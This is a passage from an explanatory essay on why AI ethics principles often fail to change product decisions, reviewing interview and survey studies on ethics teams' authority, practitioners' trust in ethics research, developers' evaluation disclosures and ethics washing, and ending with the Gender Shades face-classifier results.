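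Suppose the press criticises a company for a biased product. The company publishes a fairness principle and hires a small ethics team, but gives the team no budget and no power to require changes. Senior executives then promise investors a voice assistant by the end of September. The product manager, whose bonus depends on launch dates and user numbers, sets aside no time for fairness testing. At the start of September, with the model already trained, an engineer asks the ethics team to review it. The team finds that the assistant misunderstands speakers with one regional accent twice as often as other speakers. Recording more of these speakers and retraining the model would take eight weeks, but the deadline is four weeks away. The ethics team can argue for a delay but can't order one. The product launches on time with a plan to fix the problem later, and in October a reorganisation moves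 the product manager elsewhere.

Nobody in this story lies or rejects the principle. The details are invented, but Ali and colleagues' interviewees described similar steps. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model. Frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from colleagues whose trust they had earned, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

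Decoupling does not prove that practitioners lack authority, though. Smith and colleagues point out that it can also start lower in the organization, when staff are unsure what a principle requires or assume that someone else is responsible. In the example, an accent test that an engineer could run in an afternoon in June might have prevented the problem.

### What ethics professionals and engineers report

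The evidence for the authority explanation comes mainly from interviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all of whom did responsible AI work that directly affected products. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. They said their organisations most commonly acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some got others to listen by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. A data scientist who had noticed ethical problems said that "more senior people are making the decisions".

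Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary company with the same problems. Several groups recommended an absolute veto over AI systems, with versions of it for everyone from ordinary employees to board members. The participants were already interested in responsible AI and had just heard the findings, so their recommendations are not independent evidence. The interviewees also complained that academic metrics did not match the ones their companies used, and some hoped that product managers would eventually understand the issues without having to read large numbers of papers.

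Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics professionals at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but they resisted more when a recommendation threatened a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product.

Few of these companies had a formal procedure for raising ethical problems, so the risk fell on individuals who spoke up. Their careers depended on launches and business metrics, both of which could suffer if they delayed a product. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to end up as the whistleblower, without protection, if something went wrong. Interviewees said this pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who also tended to care most about the work.

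Some of the interviews suggest that authority depends partly on knowledge. One social scientist said it was hard to win support from leaders because neither the law nor the research was clear about what companies had to do. Engineers who learned about fairness toolkits asked whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to look for proof that the company would lose more by ignoring harm than by slowing its platform down, but he never saw evidence that concrete. Better research might have given these people more influence, even without a change in job title.

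Alessia Vlasceanu and Caroline Jay offer a more recent version of the authority view. Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but could not introduce, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They use "compliance theatre" for organisations that signal ethical commitment, for instance through tick-box procedures, without consistently acting on it.

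Vlasceanu concludes that training individual engineers harder will not solve the problem. The interviews support her claim that awareness is not enough, but they are weaker evidence that engineers already know what they need to know. An engineer can recognise that a hiring model may be unfair without knowing how to measure or correct the unfairness. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey.

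Other recent work describes organisations in similar terms. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, and many described weak enforcement of ethical standards. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares several organisations and finds that the ethics function was more visible than powerful in all of them.

However, interviewees have a reason to blame their organisation, because "the company would not let me" is a more comfortable explanation than "I didn't notice" or "I didn't want to risk my promotion". *Excuses, Excuses*, a philosophical study of AI developers' professional ethics, discusses the excuses that come with "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a product, each can plausibly say that a harm was somebody else's responsibility. Such an excuse may be true, though, and the same study argues that developers feel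 responsible for more than their assigned role.

In two studies, practitioners also said that someone else had the authority. The ethics professionals in Ali and colleagues' study said that product managers held the power. But the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as "guardrails", who uphold standards set by senior leaders, rather than "gatekeepers", who decide what ships. Product managers may have less power than their colleagues think, or people at each level may be blaming the level above.

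Ali and colleagues spoke to one man with considerable authority, a director at a large technology company. He said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. These are very few people, but their problem does not seem to be that they knew what to do and couldn't do it.

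### Surveys that point to missing knowledge

Two surveys seem to support the opposite explanation, that practitioners lack ethical knowledge. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 people in 20 countries and found that 81.8% saw a lack of ethical knowledge as a challenge, the highest figure for any item. But respondents could agree without meaning that they lacked this knowledge themselves. The 29% who were law practitioners, for example, could easily have been thinking of engineers.

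The result also depends on the choices available. Respondents rated 15 challenges the researchers took from earlier literature, none of which was about the power to delay a release. They could add their own, but people tend to work from the list in front of them. "Business interest", probably the closest item, came last, though more than half of the respondents agreed with it. After ethical knowledge, the most common answers were the absence of legal frameworks (69.7%) and of monitoring bodies (68.7%). Those fit the authority explanation at least as well, because they concern who can make a company act.

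Khan and colleagues also asked how badly seven of the challenges affected particular principles. "Extra constraints", which includes organisational politics and interruptions by management, was the worst for accountability and fairness, and 82% of respondents rated its effect on each as major or catastrophic. Respondents gave a lack of ethical knowledge milder ratings, and 52% rated its effect on transparency as moderate or less. So they saw this lack of knowledge as the most common problem but not the most damaging. Khan and colleagues suggest that training could close the knowledge gap.

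Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, asked 100 practitioners to describe the main barriers in their own words rather than choose from a fixed list. By the paper's count, ten respondents cited a lack of knowledge, mostly of AI technology rather than ethics, while at least 13 cited cost and at least 13 cited lack of time. Human bias was mentioned by 41%. More than half said they were reasonably or very familiar with AI ethics. These results give little support to the idea that practitioners mainly lack knowledge.

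"Lack of time" is also ambiguous. One respondent said that some ethical principles lengthen the schedule and require work "which isn't required for the software to be operational". The respondent may be describing a deadline that somebody else set, in which case the underlying problem is a lack of authority. This is quite likely, because 71% of the sample had worked on AI for two years or less, and people so new to the job seldom decide when a product ships. The researchers recruited 83 of the 100 respondents through Prolific, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

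Companies also influence what their staff know. When Pant and colleagues asked respondents why they were aware of AI ethics, the most common answer was workplace rules and policies. A company that gives its ethics team no authority may also teach its engineers very little about ethics, and a survey would then record a lack of knowledge.

### Telling the explanations apart

If researchers' isolation is the cause, product teams should fix more problems once they have methods that fit their data and deadlines. If lack of authority is the cause, even these methods should change little until someone can delay a launch. Teams may also need both suitable methods and the authority to act on them. The number of problems fixed before release is a better measure than the number of tests run, since a team can run a test and ignore the result.

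| What the team has | Prediction if isolation is the cause | Prediction if lack of authority is the cause | Prediction if teams need both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly fitted method, no power to delay | Few fixes | Few fixes | Few fixes |
| Well-fitted method, no power to delay | Many fixes | Few fixes | Few fixes |
| Poorly fitted method, power to delay | Few fixes | Many fixes | Few fixes |
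| Well-fitted method, power to delay | Many fixes | Many fixes | Many fixes |

Many of the interviews describe teams with poorly fitted methods and no power to delay. All three explanations predict few fixes for such teams, so interviewing more of them would not help to choose between the explanations. Teams with either a good method or authority, but not both, are much more informative.

Audits are the closest example of a good method used by people without authority. An audit examines one system, so its findings should fit that system better than a general tool does. Yet in a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out. This favours the authority explanation, but not decisively, because the 80% would include auditors whose clients had carried out all but one of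 their recommendations.

Smith and colleagues found that whether practitioners need authority depends on what they are trying to do. Product managers could review their own or their team's work and protect private data without the organisation's backing. They needed that backing for audits, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and delaying a product. The authority explanation is therefore most convincing for steps that take a lot of resources, though better research could still help with the smaller ones.

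Commitment from leaders and organisational principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely, according to Smith and colleagues. They used logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than probabilities. If the figure is a ratio of odds, the difference in practice is smaller than it sounds. Suppose 20% of product managers would carry out an audit without committed leaders. Their odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 14 times that is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of:

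3.5 / (1 + 3.5) ≈ 78%

That is about four times the original 20%, still a very large difference. But the survey can't show that leaders' commitment caused the difference, because companies with committed leaders may also hire people who know more about ethics. An organisational principle also gives a product manager both backing and a clear idea of what the company expects, so the association does not separate the effect of authority from the effect of clarity.

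The US lenders that Black and colleagues studied are the best example of teams with authority and imperfect methods. Legal pressure brought a rough method of estimating borrowers' race into regular use without a wait for a better one, as the authority explanation predicts. But when some lenders' usual way of reducing gaps between groups stopped working on complex models, they had no usable method despite having the authority to act.

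Timing also matters, because it is easier to drop an idea than to delay a finished product. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes practitioners who assessed several ideas for AI products together, weighing ethical risks alongside commercial goals. Ethical risks often took precedence in their discussions, and they rejected some ideas mainly for ethical reasons. They had no launch date to meet and could still choose other ideas. Because they did not have to give up a profitable product, this shows only that a method suited to practitioners' work can be effective when acting on it requires little sacrifice.

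Several people Ali and colleagues interviewed also had good experiences with early reviews. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee then had to approve any sensitive product. Most of those who described this process liked it. But many of the others wanted leaders to make early review compulsory, which suggests that even a method that works at this stage needs someone with the authority to require it.

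On balance, the evidence best supports the view that teams need both authority and good methods. Lack of authority seems to hold teams back more late in development, when a fix means missing a launch. Poor methods can be the bigger problem earlier on, or when testers are already free to choose their tools. A veto would not have improved the harm measurements that Harvey and colleagues' interviewees rejected as too general. The "minimum viable ethics" that Ahlawat and colleagues describe is harder to explain by poor methods, since it depends on which concerns a company rewards.

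### When people recognise different problems

Both explanations assume that people broadly agree on what the ethical problem is. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that they often don't, and that talk of a "gap" between principles and practice hides this. Their 14 interviewees in anti-trafficking work were all committed to fighting exploitation, so a simple conflict between ethics and profit would not explain most of their disagreements.

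One of them, N, worked for an organisation with a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. N saw traceable data as a danger to victims, because an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, does not record internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee, E, gathered intelligence from the dark web. E thought that when people were being exploited, "they have no right to privacy", and wanted to combine as much data as possible to find them.

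A third interviewee, A, who worked on data-driven investigations, could say little when asked whether demographic indicators might lead to racial or national profiling. Do-Ngoc and Carmel take this as a sign that A's profession had no established way to discuss the problem. They may be right, but a single awkward answer could also come from caution or tiredness.

They identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear. People may not notice it. They may notice it but give something else priority. They may want to act but lack the resources or authority, or they may pass the responsibility to someone else. The concern may also influence a design that nobody uses or maintains, as happened to some tools after the staff who built them left. Lack of authority is thus part of the explanation at only one of these points. One interviewee, D, was clear that a tool for assessing forced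 labour needed long-term work with its users, but D's fellowship provided neither the money nor the mandate for it.

This account complicates the authority explanation more than it refutes it. Interviews about obstacles are good at finding concerns that people recognised but could not act on, because they remember the frustration, but tend to miss problems that nobody noticed. Vlasceanu's engineers named familiar problems, such as inaccurate outputs and systems that are difficult to explain. They might have missed others that would be obvious to a social worker.

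Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose interviewees from varied organisations, many with a social mission, so their results may not carry over to an ordinary software company. One interviewee with a commercial background said that "we still need to drive revenue first", which sounds much more like the problem Ali and colleagues describe. The interviews also recorded what people said about their work, not what they did. E's position may be a considered moral judgment rather than a failure to see the importance of privacy. If so, E and N disagree about ethics, and neither better awareness nor more authority would resolve their disagreement.

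Authority did help one interviewee act on a concern. G worked with data on victims at an international organisation, in a unit whose job was to protect them, and could therefore refuse to share case data with the police. With the same power, E might well have stopped the launch of a system that missed victims, but probably not one that collected too much information about them.

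## How practitioners come to trust or doubt an ethics claim

Very little research shows how AI practitioners decide which AI ethics warnings to believe. The most direct evidence is probably a survey in which four of nine practitioners working on self-driving vehicles somewhat agreed that "the AI Ethics claims are trustworthy". Other evidence is indirect and comes from studies of how other groups judge other kinds of claims, such as studies of software developers' beliefs about code or school leaders' use of education research.

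### Believing a claim and trusting its author

Suppose an engineer reads that a hiring model favours some names over others. If the engineer runs the same test on the same model and gets the same result, their opinion of the researchers no longer matters much. An engineer who has no time to run the test has to trust that the researchers ran it competently and reported it honestly.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. This makes trust different from prediction. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees will not risk telling that boss about a problem. Similarly, a practitioner can confidently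 predict that a company will call its product fair and still give that claim no weight.

School leaders' answers suggest that people judge research claims separately from the researchers who make them. In the American survey, Penuel and colleagues found that 84% of leaders agreed that the claims of research studies are trustworthy, but only 51% agreed that education researchers are unbiased. So at least about a third of the leaders trusted the claims without agreeing that the researchers were unbiased.

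Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for trusting someone. The first is ability, or competence in a particular domain. A philosopher may be an expert on consent but not know how to test a language model. The second is benevolence, the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts them. An engineer might doubt this of a researcher who seems more interested in embarrassing companies than in helping them fix problems. The third is integrity, or keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A researcher might show it by publishing a result that contradicts their own theory.

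Critics who call AI ethics research an ivory tower mainly doubt researchers' ability, saying they don't understand engineering, while those who say industry has captured the field doubt their integrity. A researcher could answer the ivory tower critique by spending a year with a product team, but if the company paid for the year, that might strengthen suspicions of industry capture.

People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, and how much support they want for a claim depends on the stakes. An engineer might add one test to a product on a stranger's advice but want much stronger grounds before delaying a launch.

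The model describes one person's trust in another within an organisation. Mayer and Davis (1999) tested it in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, a 14-month study of employees, and found that a more acceptable appraisal system increased trust in top management. Employees' views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity statistically explained the link. But most engineers have never met the researchers whose papers they read. The three grounds are a useful way to sort engineers' possible doubts about ethics research, but they are not an established account of how engineers read it.

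### What to check in different kinds of claim

"Ethics claim" covers statements that need very different checks:

| Kind of claim | Example | What a practitioner can check | What usually remains to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured disparity | A hiring model calls back applicants with White-sounding names more often | Whether the same test gives the same result | The researchers' ability, if nobody can rerun the test |
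| Prediction of harm | Years of talking to a flattering chatbot will damage people's friendships | The evidence so far and the proposed mechanism | The researchers' judgment about conditions nobody has observed |
| Moral recommendation | Employers should not use software to read job applicants' emotions | The reasoning and any factual premises | The author's fairness in presenting the facts and the other side |
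| Company's statement about its own system | "We tested our model for bias and it performed well" | Whatever the company publishes or lets outsiders test | The company's integrity, including about what it left out |

A measured disparity is the easiest of these claims to check, but a practitioner also needs to know whether it applies to their own system. For example, in the hiring tests by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the result for the oldest model was correct but would mislead anyone who applied it to the newer ones.

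Predictions are harder to check because the events they describe haven't happened yet. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to make amends after discussing a conflict with a flattering chatbot. Predicting how such chatbots will affect friendships goes well beyond that result, since it concerns years of use and what people actually do. A practitioner can ask whether the effect lasts and what result would show that the prediction was wrong. But waiting for conclusive evidence means waiting until the harm has happened. And if the company responds to a warning by fixing the fault, users never suffer the predicted harm, so the warning can look like a false alarm.

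An author's credentials should matter less for a moral recommendation, because the quality of the argument depends on its premises and reasoning, which a reader can assess without knowing who wrote it. Some premises of an argument against emotion-reading software may be factual, such as that facial expressions are a poor guide to what people feel, and those need evidence. A practitioner may accept all the facts and still disagree because they give more weight to an employer's freedom to choose its methods. A survey that measures only whether practitioners find ethics claims "trustworthy" would probably record this disagreement about values as distrust.

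When a company evaluates its own system, the main worry is usually its interest in the result rather than its ability, because it usually knows the system better than anyone else does. Suppose a company runs ten tests for bias, passes four and publishes only those. An outsider who reran those four would confirm the results and still have a false picture of the model. To detect the problem, the outsider would need to know which tests the company had planned or run.

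### What developers base their beliefs on

*Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) gives some idea of how much weight practitioners place on research. The researchers emailed a survey to about 2,500 software developers at Microsoft and received 564 responses. Respondents said how far they agreed with 16 claims about software quality, most of them taken from research, such as "code reviews improve software quality". They then ranked the influences on up to two of their strongest opinions.

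Respondents chose personal experience 1,033 times and almost always ranked it first. They chose peers 674 times, mentors or managers 499 times and research papers 257 times. Even articles in industry magazines ranked above research papers. If everyone explained two opinions, personal experience influenced about 92% of them and research papers about 23%.

The counts may understate the influence of research, since a colleague or manager may have passed on something they learned from a paper. Developers also agreed most strongly with the claim about code reviews, which is one of the best-supported findings in the field, so they could hold a well-founded belief without knowing the studies behind it.

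Their experience could mislead them, though. Developers on one large project tended to think that teams spread across different places produce worse code, while developers on another tended to think that such teams' code is just as good. Devanbu and colleagues examined the records of both projects and found that distance had very little effect on code quality in either. Beliefs that practitioners and academics share can also lack evidence. Both groups widely believe that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system, but *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) cites a study of 171 industry projects that found no evidence for this.

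It can still be reasonable to doubt a paper that contradicts experience. Devanbu and colleagues explain why with a formula for the risk that a statistically significant finding is false:

risk of a false finding = (1 − π)α / (π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the probability that the claim was true, as judged before the study. α is the chance that the study finds an effect that does not exist, and β is the chance that it misses one that does. If α is the usual 0.05 and β is almost zero, the risk that a positive finding is false is about 5% for a reader who gave the claim an even chance of being true. The risk is 13% for a reader who gave it a 25% chance, and 49% for one who gave it a 5% chance. Two engineers who start with different views of a claim can therefore read the same paper, reason correctly and still reach different opinions.

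This matters most for small experiments with human participants. In a very large study, a surprising result is much less likely to be due to chance, though a flawed method could still produce one. Devanbu and colleagues recommend especially large and rigorous experiments on subjects where developers hold strong opinions. The same advice would suit ethics researchers who want to convince sceptical engineers.

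None of the 16 claims concerned ethics, and all the respondents worked for one company. If AI practitioners do judge ethics claims mainly by experience, the consequences could be worse than for code. A developer usually hears about a crash because users report it. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model may never learn that a model was involved, and the developer is even less likely to find out about the error. Harm to a small group is particularly easy to miss. An engineer who has never seen the problem may take this as evidence against the paper, even though they would have seen nothing whether or not the paper was right.

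### Whom machine learning researchers trust

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how much they would trust five organisations, chosen at random from a longer list, to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), with 2 meaning "a fair amount".

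Respondents trusted scientific organisations most. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations both averaged above 2, compared with 1.98 for the European Union and 1.74 for the United Nations. Among technology companies, respondents placed relatively more trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and they trusted Facebook the least of the American companies. Respondents who worked in the US rated the US military 0.73, whereas the American public had rated it 1.56 in a similar survey a year earlier.

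These ratings suggest that technical experts don't dismiss academic or scientific bodies, which is weak evidence against a general hostility to the ivory tower. But many of the respondents were academics, who may well rate scientific associations highly because they belong to them. Zhang and colleagues asked about trusting an organisation with power, which depends heavily on its benevolence and integrity. Someone might trust a scientific association in this way and still think that most AI ethics papers are poor. The company ratings are also old, since the survey predates ChatGPT and OpenAI's enormous growth.

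A practitioner can share the concern behind a body of research without trusting any particular paper in it. The same researchers took many ethical problems seriously. They thought preventing bias in criminal justice was among the five issues that companies and governments most needed to manage carefully over the next ten years, and they rated bias in hiring somewhat lower.

### Whether trust in research leads to use

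One might expect people who find research credible to use it more. Penuel and colleagues expected this too, and their data from 733 school leaders mostly failed to show it. They compared attitudes and working conditions with instrumental use (research informs a particular decision) and conceptual use (it changes how someone understands a problem):

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with instrumental use | Correlation with conceptual use |
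| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that research is credible | .07 | .28 |
| Belief that research is valuable | .23 | .52 |
| Regular occasions to discuss research | .62 | .39 |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. That share is about 0.5% for credibility and instrumental use, and about 38% for regular discussion and instrumental use.

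Imprecise questions can make a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides it by the square root of the two scales' reliabilities multiplied together. For credibility and instrumental use, these were .74 and .93:

0.068 / √(0.74 × 0.93) ≈ 0.08

The corrected figure is still tiny, so imprecise measurement does not explain the missing relationship. The result is also slightly odd given the theory of trust. Acting on research is usually riskier than thinking about it, so trust should matter more for instrumental use than for conceptual use, but among the school leaders it mattered less.

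Penuel and colleagues suggest that conceptual use of research, which changes how someone thinks, can happen while that person reflects alone, whereas instrumental use, which informs a decision, may depend on discussion with others. If so, a person's private opinion of research could affect their thinking without affecting what their organisation decides. A product manager might find an ethics paper convincing but have no meeting in which to raise it. Another with no strong opinion of research might use a study because a colleague brought it to a design review.

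For AI companies, this would mean that a better reputation won't help researchers change many decisions unless somebody makes time to discuss their work. The idea is plausible, but correlations can't establish it. Leaders who already use research may bring it up in meetings, so using research could lead to discussing it. A superintendent who expects staff to support their proposals with evidence could also cause both.

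The two scales also overlap. The researchers measured discussion partly by asking how often research came up in meetings about choosing a curriculum, and instrumental use partly by asking how often people used research when adopting one. For many respondents these were probably the same event, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. Both scales relied on self-reports, and respondents who exaggerated one answer may well have exaggerated the other.

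The weak correlation for credibility also doesn't show that trust is irrelevant. Most school leaders already trusted research, and if everyone in a group has enough trust to act, small differences in trust may not affect what they do. AI practitioners who think much less of ethics research could have too little trust to act on it. A fairly simple experiment would give a better answer. A company could measure the trust of everyone on its product teams, give a random half of the teams a regular meeting about relevant research, and compare the teams' later decisions.

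### What people need before they rely on a developer's claims

Practitioners also have to judge what vendors publish about their own models. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people, most of them practitioners, about labels for AI models that resemble the energy labels on European washing machines. The sample labels graded two image-recognition models on energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. They did not cover bias or most other ethical concerns, so the interviews are only indirect evidence of how practitioners judge ethics claims.

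The most popular idea was for an independent authority to issue the labels, but the interviewees struggled to say who it should be. Nearly half worried that an authority might not be objective. One thought that companies could bribe it, and another recalled cheating with organic food labels. A data scientist said that a label with "a university stamp" would seem more trustworthy. For this person, distance from industry was a reason to trust academics, though critics of the ivory tower consider it a fault.

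Others wanted to check for themselves. The head of an AI start-up doubted that he could rely on a label and preferred to test models himself. A software developer liked the idea of open access to the labelling system because he could see whether it worked as he expected. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the two biggest sources of trust were a responsible authority and personal experience. The Microsoft developers relied most on experience.

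Someone could trust an accurate label and still choose the wrong product because they misunderstood its terms. On the labels, "robustness" meant resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes to an image, but one interviewee took it to mean that the model seldom makes things up.

The interviewees volunteered through mailing lists and social media, and people who think labels are pointless had little reason to do so. Five of the interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers. Fischer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, labels increased trust in AI, while another found no evidence that they did.

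More experienced readers of test results had more specific demands. For Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, 12 people who test AI systems, build them or work on policy described what they need to know about a published score. (The paper lists 12 interviewees but gives the number as ten in places.) Four needs came up repeatedly:

- **Reproducibility:** whether someone else could run the test again.
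- **Completeness:** whether the documentation explains what the score means and where the test falls short.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outsider reported the result.
- **Comparability:** whether two scores come from tests run in the same way.

Reproducibility reduces the need for trust, because a sceptic can repeat the work. Readers who can't repeat it can use its provenance to see whose integrity they are relying on. All the policy interviewees raised provenance, which makes sense, since they are less likely to have the time or equipment to run a test.

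Reuel, Chim and their co-authors examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring method in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

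For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's published scores on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of the disagreements may be false, because the software that matched different names for the same test was right only 77.4% of the time in a check. Real differences may come from different test settings rather than dishonesty, but readers can't tell which without knowing the settings.

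Most of this evidence concerns what models can do. Safety tests compared well in that developers were the only source in just 0.8% of cases, against 15.1% for tests of AI agents.

### What developers leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, an overlapping team (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at social effects. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

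Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside papers averaged 2.64. The gap is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject and kept only those that had passed peer review. A paper found in a search for bias evaluations would almost always contain one, while a developer scored zero for every subject missing from its report. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test could earn a 3 if its developer described it well.

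Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8%) mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. Outsiders rarely reported on these conditions either, because they can't know whom a company hired, where, or on what terms unless it tells them. They also can't measure the electricity used to train a model, though they can test the finished model for bias without the company's help.

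Developers sometimes reported more in the past. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta published detailed evaluations of bias for several early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. A company that has already published a measurement can't easily claim that such a measurement is impossible, though newer systems may be harder to measure.

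In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happened only if they helped the product or its business results, "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies stayed silent about the environment because they did not want to look bad. The political climate had led one company to play down its work on bias. But interviewees also mentioned a shortage of staff and of good methods, particularly for subjects such as bias that depend heavily on context.

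When a result is missing from a report, the company may have found something embarrassing, chosen not to look, or not known how to measure it. Readers cannot tell which from the report, and a suspicious reader will probably assume the worst.

### Suspicion of ethics washing

Ethics washing means displaying ethical commitment for the sake of reputation without changing conduct. Practitioners have some reason to suspect it. Companies publish principles but give their ethics teams no power to enforce them, and some interviewees at AI developers openly described reporting as a matter of business advantage. Practitioners who suspect ethics washing doubt the company's integrity, so more proof of its technical skill will do little to reassure them.

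It is unclear how common this suspicion is among AI practitioners. None of the surveys described here included a question about whether people dismiss ethics claims as publicity, and the worries about bribed certifiers came from a handful of interviews.

A claim can be true even if the motive behind it is bad. A company may test its skin-cancer software on dark skin only to win hospital contracts, but the hospitals still benefit if the test is sound. Suspicion is a good reason to ask for the data and settings, but it doesn't justify ignoring them once the company has supplied them.

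Economists' work on signalling, which Fischer and colleagues apply to AI labels, helps explain which claims deserve more trust. A signal reveals something about its sender if it would be difficult or risky to fake. Almost any company can state publicly that it values fairness, whatever it intends to do. Publishing the full settings of a fairness test is riskier, because outsiders may repeat the test and find that the result was wrong. Announcing the tests in advance and promising to publish every result would be riskier still, and would also prevent the company in the earlier example from hiding the six tests it failed.

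Developers can use even good documentation as publicity. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", where a developer might present a high score for complete documentation as if it showed that the underlying test was good. They therefore do not award grades or set a pass mark, though they admit that this can't fully prevent the misreading.

Treating every disclosure as ethics washing also does harm, because a company then gains little by admitting a fault and may prefer to say nothing. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith. This would reduce one risk of disclosure, but readers could still react more harshly to a company that admits a fault than to one that keeps quiet.

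Practitioners are well placed to recognise ethics washing by their own employer. An engineer who has watched a team ignore its fairness principle for three launches in a row has better evidence about that principle than an outsider. That experience is a much poorer guide to other companies, and poorer still to university research. But companies and academics both call their work "AI ethics", and some academics take company funding. An engineer who has learned to ignore the company's principles could easily come to ignore a careful measurement from a university too.

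## Two disputed papers and how companies responded

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-wrote two of the best-known papers in AI ethics. She was working at Microsoft when the first came out and at Google when she submitted the second, and each paper criticised her employer's technology. Microsoft's research lab publicised the first. Google told her to retract the second or take her name off it, and she left in the resulting dispute, which grew to include whether the company had fired her.

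### How *Gender Shades* tested face classifiers

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photo of their face. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, offered these services to developers, whose software could send in a photo and get back the label "male" or "female".

Existing collections of test photos were badly suited to the job. In one US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a service could misclassify all of those women and still score over 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each face on a six-point skin-type scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as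 lighter and the last three as darker. They labeled each person's sex based on names, titles and appearance.

In April and May 2017, the services mislabelled these shares of each group:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
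| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The last column hides most of the problem. Microsoft's overall error rate is an average of its four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photos:

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% ≈ 6.3%

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the photos but accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's mistakes. Those mistakes amounted to 4.4% of all the photos, out of a total error rate of 6.3%. A customer who saw only the overall accuracy of 93.7% would not have known that the errors were concentrated in one group.

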